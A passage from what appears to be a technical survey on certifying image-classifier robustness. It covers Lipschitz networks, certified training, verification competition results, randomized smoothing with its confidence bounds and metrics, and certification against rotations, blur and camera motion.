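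Timeouts can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues give results for two CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ radius of 2/255, with 1,000 seconds per image. The standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and 6.6% of the images timed out. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and 14.3% timed out. The true share of images classified correctly and robustly is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

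### Certificates from a known Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant L is a bound on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is known, one ordinary run of the network gives a certificate. Brau and colleagues state the result for general norms. For L2 it is

r = margin / (√2 L).

A change of length r to the input moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L·r. The margin is the difference between two of those scores, and it shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. In that case, the margin shrinks by √2 times the distance the scores move. The answer therefore can't change while √2·L·r is smaller than the margin.

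In the example, the first layer stretches every change in the input by a factor of exactly √2. The ReLUs never enlarge a change, and the output layer only copies their values and adds a constant, so L = √2. The certified L2 radius is 0.6 / (√2 · √2) = 0.3, which is also the exact L2 distance to the boundary. The L∞ version divides by 2L, with L measured in the L∞ norm. That L is 2 here, so the radius is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15, the same as with interval bounds.

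The L2 result is exact because the first layer stretches all directions equally. An ordinary trained layer stretches some directions much more than others. The usual bound on L multiplies the largest stretch of every layer, as if the direction each layer stretches most always fed into the direction the next layer stretches most. Ten layers that each stretch by a factor of at most 2 give a bound of 1,024. The certified radius shrinks as this bound grows, even if L itself is far smaller.

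Designers avoid this by using only layers with a constant of 1, ideally ones that preserve length exactly. The largest such networks so far, with up to two billion parameters, are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). These networks mix the features at each position in the image with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Networks usually combine neighbouring positions with convolutions, but Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so they use plain shifts. In place of ReLU, their networks take the absolute value of some features and leave the rest unchanged.

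Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is hard because an ordinary gradient step does not preserve orthogonality. Earlier designs rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a very nearly orthogonal one, computed from a few terms of a series. Once per pass through the training data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

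### Training a network so that loose bounds suffice

Certified training for L∞ also changes the network to make the proof easier. Its training loss includes a certified loss, usually computed from interval bounds on the margins over a whole ball around each training image. This certified loss is at least as large as the worst loss anywhere in the ball.

Training can improve the bounds by enlarging the true margins or by finding weights on which interval arithmetic loses less. A network with one unit, h = ReLU(x₂), and margin 2h − 0.4 shows the second effect. Its margin is identical to that of the original network throughout the ball of radius 0.25. But x₁ no longer appears, so no terms have to cancel, and interval bounds certify every radius below 0.3 instead of 0.15. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, methods based on interval bounds currently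 give the best results in certified training, although tighter bounds exist.

These networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images, because the training rules out many useful sets of weights. Most methods therefore relax the training objective by increasing ε gradually, or by combining the certified loss with the loss on ordinary or attacked images. One method, SABR, propagates only a small box around an attacked image. Its training loss is not a sound bound, but any resulting certificate is still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

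The less weight training puts on the certified loss, the more certified accuracy depends on the verifier. MTL-IBP, for example, trains on a weighted sum of the certified loss and the loss under attack. One published CIFAR-10 network trained this way for a radius of 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.4% with an incomplete verifier and 63.2% with a complete one. For a network trained at 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%, so the complete verifier added less than one point.

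*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* also compares the methods after tuning each with the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain interval training, introduced in 2019, reached 35.35% certified accuracy. The best earlier result for any of the methods compared was 35.44%, and the difference is well within the variation between training runs. Progress at this radius seems to have stopped. Certified accuracy improved more at smaller radii, rising from 27.7% to 30.7% at 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 × 64 pixels).

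Nearly all of these figures are somewhat too high as estimates for new images, because the comparison used test-set results to choose training settings, as is common in this area. Repeating it on CIFAR-10 with a separate validation set gave worse trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255.

### The verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each task has a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. In 2026, the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, some of them about properties other than local robustness. α,β-CROWN won with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant,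 finished a close second.

These are α,β-CROWN's results on four of the image benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per task | Proved | Counterexample | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
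| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

None of these rows gives a certified accuracy, because the benchmark designers chose the tasks. For the first three benchmarks, they removed images whose robustness was easy to prove. The VGG-16 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN completed every task on the largest network but left more than a third open on the smallest, at an L∞ radius of only 1/255. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU, and a small enough change leaves most of the ReLUs in even a huge network stable. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. The designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, and the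 lower figure is the safer one.)

Older problems have become much easier to solve. The competition still includes a set of 186 tasks on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 units each. When researchers first attempted these tasks, some runs took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve every task within the limit of 116 seconds.

Longer time limits often add little. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* found that reducing the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best trade-offs unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

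### Current certified accuracies

The table lists recent deterministic results. "Clean" is the accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Images | Norm and radius | Clean | Certified | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | 39.8% | 30.7% | *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* |
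| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The L∞ figures for CIFAR-10 are 12 to 14 points higher than those Wong and colleagues reported in 2018. The 81.7% in the fourth row does not represent a stronger guarantee than the 66.0% in the first, because an L2 ball of radius 36/255 is too small to contain the L∞ ball of radius 2/255.

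The two CIFAR-10 rows for L2 describe a single network with 512 million parameters, which Hu and colleagues trained with added synthetic images. Without those images, their 256-million-parameter network reached 73.2% at 36/255. The ImageNet rows describe two separate networks, and the one trained for the larger radius had 16 points lower clean accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, LipNeXt beat the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison by about 8 points. At 36/255 it led by only half a point, but only the earlier network had been trained with synthetic images.

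On ImageNet, deterministic methods still lag well behind the noise-based classifier of Cohen and colleagues, which reached 49% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, more than three times 36/255.

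## Certifying a classifier by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing produces certificates without analysing the network. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved how far an input can move before that answer can change, and their proof applies to networks of any size or design. The certificate covers this noise-based classifier instead of the original network, and has a small, stated chance of being false.

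### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The original network f is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest,

where η is random noise. Each input value receives its own independent normal random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

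r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network classifies 80% of a picture's noisy copies as "cat" and 15% as "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.842 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) = −1.036, so r = 0.25 × 1.878 = 0.47. Most implementations replace pB with 1 − pA, the largest value it can have. This simplifies the formula to r = σΦ⁻¹(pA) and gives 0.42 here.

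The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On an ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 194, while typical certified radii are around 1.

### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and we know only pA, the probability of A at x. For a change δ, the proof finds the lowest probability of A at x + δ that any base classifier with that pA could have.

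The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two overlapping clouds of points. The worst base classifier answers A on a region that holds a share pA of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. To build that region, one should start with the points that are most common in the first cloud relative to the second. That ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

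The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. When the input moves towards it by ‖δ‖, the length of the change, the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the cat example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the probability of "cat" from 0.80 to 0.60 at worst, and a change of 0.42 can lower it to 0.50.

Because this worst case is a possible base classifier, nobody can certify a larger ball from the probabilities alone. For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. For example, the classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 at the point (1, 1) has pA = 0.841 with σ = 0.2 and pA = 0.977 with σ = 0.1. Both give r = 0.2, which is the distance from the point to the boundary.

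For other base classifiers, r can be much too small. One example is a classifier that takes a single number and outputs "no" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "yes" elsewhere. With σ = 1, about 55% of the noisy copies of 0 fall outside that interval, so the smoothed classifier outputs "yes" at 0. It also outputs "yes" at every other input, because even fewer of the noisy copies fall inside the interval. No change to the input can therefore alter its output, yet the formula gives a radius of only 0.12 at 0. The certificate also doesn't apply to the base classifier's output at 0, which is "no".

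Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, describe another way to derive the same radius. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(pA) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so it cannot reach zero within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) of the input. The noise keeps this constant small without the special layers that a Lipschitz network needs.

They also tested whether measuring the gradient of pA would enlarge the radius. It does, but their gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were marginal.

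### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, with their usual settings, has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA, a number that is at or below the true pA with probability at least 1 − α. They use α = 0.001 and the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of samples.
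4. If the bound is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise return the class and r = σΦ⁻¹(bound).

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the class that wins a sample tends to have a larger share of the votes in that sample than its true probability. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because the true probability of the wrong class is at most 1/2, so step 4 abstains unless the confidence bound fails.

With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the bound falls to 0.867 and the radius to 0.56.

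If all n votes agree, the bound is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, it is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81. The radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5, even for a network that gives the same answer everywhere. Extra samples raise this cap slowly. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

The cap also makes it easy to check published results. Cohen and colleagues' summary table for ImageNet lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0, but their sample size is too small to certify that radius at that noise level. Their detailed table gives a certified accuracy at that radius of 0% for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1.0.

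Step 4 also abstains when pA is below 1/2, even when the runner-up is far behind. With pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.10, the formula with both probabilities gives a radius of 0.58σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses that formula to certify such inputs. The formula requires confidence bounds on several probabilities at once, which makes each bound looser. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes tend to go to a single runner-up, so the simpler version usually loses little.

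### How often a certificate is false

For any input, the chance that the random noise leads the procedure to return a false certificate is at most α, the failure probability. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 inputs, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10, and nobody can tell which ones they are.

This hardly affects certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that turns the measured share into a lower bound on the true share for the same test images. For their measured share of 43% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.5, the lower bound is 42.8% with 99.9% confidence.

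If individual certificates matter, a smaller α is better. With α set to one in ten million, all 10,000 certificates are true at once with probability at least 99.9%, and the cap on the radius falls only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Rerunning the procedure until it returns a large enough radius invalidates the guarantee, because every run has its own chance of error.

If a smoothing certificate is true, there are no counterexamples within its radius, and α is the chance that the certificate as a whole is false. Testing random points in a ball shows only that most of the ball is safe. If the base network gives the same answer at 100,000 random points, then by the same arithmetic it gives that answer on at least 99.993% of the ball, with 99.9% confidence, but the remaining 0.007% may still contain counterexamples.

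### The deployed prediction is also an estimate

The definition of g uses exact probabilities, which aren't available in practice. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a prediction procedure that takes less computation. It runs the base classifier on perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and returns the leading class if its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance. Otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

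On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, predicting an image's class from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, while computing a certificate took 110 seconds. The prediction procedure abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

The certificate makes a wrong answer unlikely, but an attacker can still make the system abstain without leaving the certified ball. In the cat example, if "dog" receives all the other votes, the radius is 0.42, and a change of length 0.3 can lower the probability of "cat" to 0.60. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the leading class needs 67 votes, and "cat" would receive about 60, so the system would abstain more than nine times out of ten. With 1,000 copies, it would almost always answer "cat".

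### Comparison with deterministic certificates

| | Verifier | Lipschitz network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object certified | The network itself | The network itself | The smoothed classifier |
| Kind of guarantee | Certain, if the verifier is sound | Certain | False with probability at most α |
| Norms | Mostly L∞ | Mostly L2 | L2 with normal noise, others with other noise |
| Model size | Usually up to a few million parameters | Up to two billion so far, with special layers | Any |
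| Cost per input | Up to 1,000 seconds or more | One run of the network | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
| Meaning of failure | A counterexample, a loose bound or a timeout | The margin is too small for the radius | The vote is too close, or there are too few samples |

The type of noise determines which norm the certificate covers. Uniform noise, for example, gives L1 certificates. Smoothing with random transformations instead of noise gives certificates against changes such as rotation, and random masking gives certificates against adversarial patches.

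Smoothing's main advantage is its higher certified accuracy on large images. On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 37%, against 22.4% for Hu and colleagues' network. Brau and colleagues argue that the computation and the probabilistic guarantee strongly hinder smoothing's use. The computation matters most when a system needs a certificate for each input as it arrives. It matters less when testing a finished model, where taking hours is acceptable. The probability of error can be made very small with little extra computation.

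### Faster ways to estimate the radius

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a small first sample to decide how many more noisy copies each input needs. This cut the time for one ImageNet evaluation from 962 to 250 minutes, with a planned loss of at most 0.05 in radius. The algorithm counts the first sample again in the final bound, so the stated confidence doesn't strictly follow. Computing that bound from fresh samples only would fix this.

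*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) predicts the radius instead of sampling enough votes to prove it. On 19% to 23% of the test inputs, the prediction was larger than the sampled radius, by roughly 30% on average. Such predictions are not certificates, but they could help choose which inputs to certify.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best sampled result in its comparison. A radius computed from an approximation is a certificate only if a proof also bounds the approximation error, so an assessor should check for that proof before comparing the 81.0% with sampled results.

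### Removing the noise before classifying

An ordinary network classifies noisy images badly, so smoothing it directly gives low accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Together they can serve as the base classifier, because the proof assumes nothing about it.

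Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used diffusion models as denoisers. These image generators learn to remove noise of many different strengths. For each noisy copy, the method

1. finds the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ,
2. rescales the copy to the brightness range that the model expects at that step,
3. runs the model once to estimate the clean image, and
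4. classifies the estimate.

A diffusion model normally removes noise over many steps, but a single step was faster and gave more accurate classifications. Carlini and colleagues think a single step is more accurate because each further step adds a little new noise and can destroy information about the original image. Because their diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, the researchers halve every radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

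In this method, the diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. For each training image, they adjust the noise so that the denoised result is harder to classify, then train the classifier on that result. The certification procedure stays the same.

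The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 29% (68%) |
| Images tested | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |

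The results in the last column come from only 100 images. A result of 74 out of 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 65% to 82%, so the lead over 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 could be due to chance. The gap at a radius of 3.0 is too large to be explained by chance.

On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% certified accuracy after retraining the classifier on denoised images, while Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 62.8% with a smaller classifier. At 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues did better, with 46.6% against 35.5%.

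### Choosing the noise level for each input

A single σ suits either small or large radii, but not both. In one set of CIFAR-10 results with a diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.25 gave 57.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 but 0% at 1.0, which is above the cap for that σ. Using σ = 1.0 gave 32.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 19.3% at 1.0.

Choosing the best σ for each input can make the certificate false. The proof assumes that x and every changed input x′ receive noise of the same strength. If the system would choose a different σ at x′, the votes at x don't guarantee its answer there. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case in which an earlier method of this kind returns an invalid radius.

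*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by also certifying the choice of σ. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, with a certified radius within which its choice stays the same. A second smoothed classifier uses that σ to classify the input and has its own certified radius. The smaller radius holds for the whole system, with a failure probability no greater than the sum of the two certificates' failure probabilities. The paper also formalises its proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing with the same number of samples (10,000).

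Sun and colleagues report gains such as 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but these are relative improvements over another adaptive method (from 39.2% to 45.3% certified accuracy). A fixed σ often does better. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 gave certified accuracies of 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, while the adaptive system gave 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%. The adaptive system is useful when one model has to cover a wide range of radii, but for a specification with a single radius, tuning a fixed σ is the better first choice.

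### Large images and L∞ changes

An L2 certificate of radius r covers L∞ changes of up to r/√d, where d is the number of input values. With normal noise, no proof that uses only pA and pB can certify a larger L∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change with L2 length greater than r, some base classifier has the same pA and pB but produces a smoothed classifier that gives a different answer. An L∞ ball of radius greater than r/√d contains such changes at its corners.

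This makes large L∞ radii impossible to certify on large images. Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 on an ImageNet image requires an L2 radius of 12.2. Since the certified L2 radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

On small images, smoothing can compete at small L∞ radii. Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy of 65.5% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5 implies at least 65.5% at an L∞ radius of 2/255, close to the best deterministic result of 66.0%. Their network also had higher clean accuracy (91.2% against 83.5%), though it was pretrained on a much larger image collection. Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 in this way requires an L2 radius of 1.74. At 1.75, the best certified accuracy in Sun and colleagues' comparison is 8.8%, far below the 35.5% that deterministic methods reach at 8/255.

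It is less clear whether image size also limits L2 certificates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem by Wu and colleagues (2021) and concludes that the largest L2 radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The theorem's bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a fraction pA of the noise. For normal noise, that ball's radius grows in proportion to σ√d, so at a fixed σ the bound stays near 5σ. The bound shrinks only if σ does, as in Xia and colleagues' example, where σ = 1/√d.

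Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate a larger σ, because noise destroys less of their recognisable content. However, *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that raising σ too far can shrink the certified radius. For a class that occupies a narrow cone of the input space, the radius first rises with σ and then falls to zero, because most of the noisy inputs land outside the cone. In another of the paper's examples, the largest radius attainable with any σ falls as the number of input dimensions grows.

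### The average certified radius

Many papers summarise smoothing results by the average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* shows that a useless classifier can score well on it. A classifier that always predicts the same class receives the largest possible radius on every input of that class, and this maximum grows without limit as the number of noise samples increases.

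The paper compares such a classifier with one that has pA = 0.9 for the correct class on every input. The comparison uses two equally common classes, σ = 1, and α = 0.001.

| Samples per input | Always the same answer | pA = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of samples grows, and beyond 200 samples the constant classifier stays ahead, even though it is wrong on half the inputs.

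Progress on easy inputs can also raise the average substantially. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an input's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The paper found that training methods with better averages than plain training on noisy images had lower pA on hard inputs. Its own training method, which discards hard inputs and concentrates on easy ones, set a new record for the average on CIFAR-10. The paper recommends replacing the average with the distribution of pA across the test set. Readers can calculate certified accuracy at any radius from that distribution if σ and the number of samples are also reported.

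## Certifying rotations, blur, lighting and other semantic changes

In a one-channel image of 32 × 32 pixels whose left half is black and whose right half is white, shifting the edge by one pixel switches 32 pixels between black and white. The L∞ distance between the two images is 1.0 and the L2 distance is √32, about 5.7. An L∞ ball of radius 1.0 contains every possible image, so an L∞ certificate could cover the shift only if the network gave every image the same answer. An L2 ball of radius 5.7 includes every image an attacker could make by repainting any 32 pixels, and the largest customary L2 radius is 1.0. Lighting changes can also produce large distances. Adding 0.4 to every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph moves it an L2 distance of about 22.

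Semantic perturbations, such as rotations and lighting changes, vary a meaningful parameter like an angle or a brightness. A certificate for them needs a perturbation set defined by that parameter.

### A transformation and a range

Write T(x, θ) for the image that a transformation with parameter θ makes from x, and Θ for the allowed range of θ. The claim becomes:

for all θ in Θ, f(T(x, θ)) = f(x).

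For rotations, Θ might be all angles from −5° to 5°. This range is a ball in parameter space, which has one dimension, whereas the image space has 3,072. As θ varies, T(x, θ) traces a curve through the space of images. The certificate covers only that curve, so it usually doesn't cover a rotated image with one pixel altered by a single step. As with a radius, the range must be small enough that the true class doesn't change (an arrow sign turned by 90° has a different meaning).

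The pixels of a rotated image rarely line up with the original grid. With bilinear interpolation, a program finds each pixel's value by rotating the pixel's position back into the original image and taking a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Positions outside the original need a padding rule. The interpolation and padding rules are both part of T, so a certificate for one pair of rules doesn't cover images made with another.

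The choice of padding alone can change how many images are certified. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images against camera turns of up to 2.5° when they filled the gap left by the turn with black, and 42% when they filled it by repeating the edge pixels.

Some transformations produce only a finite number of images. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) treats blurs whose window is a whole number of pixels wide. The window cannot be wider than the image, so one can run the network on every blurred version of an image. Rotation angles vary continuously, so certifying a range of them requires a proof.

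### Haze and blur as an extra layer

The easiest continuous changes to certify are linear in θ. *DeepCert* (2021) models haze as x′ = (1 − θ)x + θC, where C is the colour of the haze. For a fixed photograph x, this is a linear layer with a single input θ, weights C − x and offset x. Putting this layer in front of the classifier gives a network with one input, which an ordinary verifier can check over an interval of θ without approximating T.

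*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) uses such a layer for blur, sharpening and camera shake. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the weights form the kernel. For example, a kernel with weight 1 − 8θ/9 at the centre and θ/9 on each of the eight neighbours goes from no blur at θ = 0 to an even 3 × 3 average at θ = 1. The weights are linear in θ, so the pixel values are too. The method certified inputs on several standard benchmarks where the earlier baseline certified none.

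These kernels follow fixed patterns. VeriDou, the framework in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), covers a continuous space of kernels and can combine them with independent noise in each pixel.

### Enclosing a rotation between straight lines

As an image rotates, its pixel values do not change linearly with the angle, so the rotated images form a curve. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that its verifier can handle any set made of polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces, so the curve must first be enclosed in such a shape. DeepG, the system that Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) describe in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, encloses it by finding two straight lines for every pixel, one that stays below the pixel's value and one that stays above it across the whole range of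 angles.

Their example is one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles from 0 to π/4 radians (45°):

1. Sample some angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. Fit the closest line that stays at or below all the samples, which is 1.07 − 0.90θ. This line is not yet a valid bound. At θ = 0 it gives 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1.
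3. Bound how far the line can rise above the true curve between the samples. The program computes a limit on how fast the gap can change, so the gap anywhere in a short interval is at most its value at the midpoint plus that limit times half the width. The program keeps splitting the intervals with the highest bounds until it knows the largest gap to within 0.02. Here it finds 0.08.
4. Lower the line by 0.08 + 0.02. The result, 0.97 − 0.90θ, is below the curve at every angle.

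An ordinary verifier then takes the lines for all the pixels as its input set. Propagating intervals through each operation of the rotation is simpler but loses precision at every step. For MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77% of the correctly classified images, while interval bounds certified none.

Training greatly affected the certified share. With DeepG and the same shifts, the share was 12% for an ordinary MNIST network, 46.5% after training on shifted images, and 77% when the training also included adversarial pixel noise. The noise probably helps because the verifier treats the gap between a pixel's two lines much like noise.

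### Rotating by up to 5° either way

Straight lines fit the curve badly over a wide range of angles. In a 64 × 64 image from Tiny ImageNet, a corner pixel is 44.5 pixels from the centre. As the rotation goes from −5° to 5°, the point in the original image that supplies this pixel's value moves 7.8 pixels and may cross several edges.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, therefore cut this range into 500 pieces of 0.02°. Within a piece, each source point stays within 0.008 pixels of its position at the middle angle. Bilinear interpolation can change a value by at most √2 per pixel of movement, so every value stays within 0.011, or 2.8/255, of its value at the middle angle. Each piece fits inside a small L∞ ball around the image rotated to the middle angle, and the lines enclose it even more tightly. Neighbouring pieces share an endpoint, so together they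 cover every angle in the range.

The verifier has to prove all 500 claims, which it did for 18% of the 100 images tested, taking 3.7 seconds per image. If it fails on one piece, the whole range loses its certificate. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) split rotations of up to 40° either way into 200 pieces on MNIST. Its verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces, but only 15% of the images passed on every piece.

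Splitting becomes expensive when there are several parameters. Cutting each of three parameters into 500 pieces produces 125 million boxes.

A faster method can split a range of transformations into smaller pieces in the same amount of time. Super-DeepG, a tool by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, replaces DeepG's line-fitting solver with a formula and processes all the pixels at once on a graphics processor. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 30° split into 1° pieces, both tools certified 98% of the images, but DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds.

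*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) presents another successor, PWL, which uses several line segments per pixel instead of one line. With 6° pieces, PWL certified 91% of the same MNIST images, while Super-DeepG certified 86%. Smaller pieces were a better use of time than extra segments, since Super-DeepG certified 98% with them in a small fraction of the 28 seconds PWL took.

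Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) put the most emphasis on speed in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. Their verifier, FGV, uses looser bounds and is fast enough to run during training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, it certified 63.2% of images for rotations of up to 10°, using 100,000 pieces. On a network without that training, it certified at most 23%, while Super-DeepG reached 65%. For L∞ balls too, loose bounds work better on networks trained with them.

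Certified percentages from different papers are not always comparable. Balunović and colleagues report certifying 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly, for rotations of up to 10°. The network classified 71.2% of all images correctly, so its certified accuracy was 62.5%.

### A moving camera

Rotating a picture in its own plane is the same as rolling the camera about its line of sight. Turning or moving the camera changes the perspective as well. If the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, a 3 × 3 matrix called a homography describes the change:

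H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

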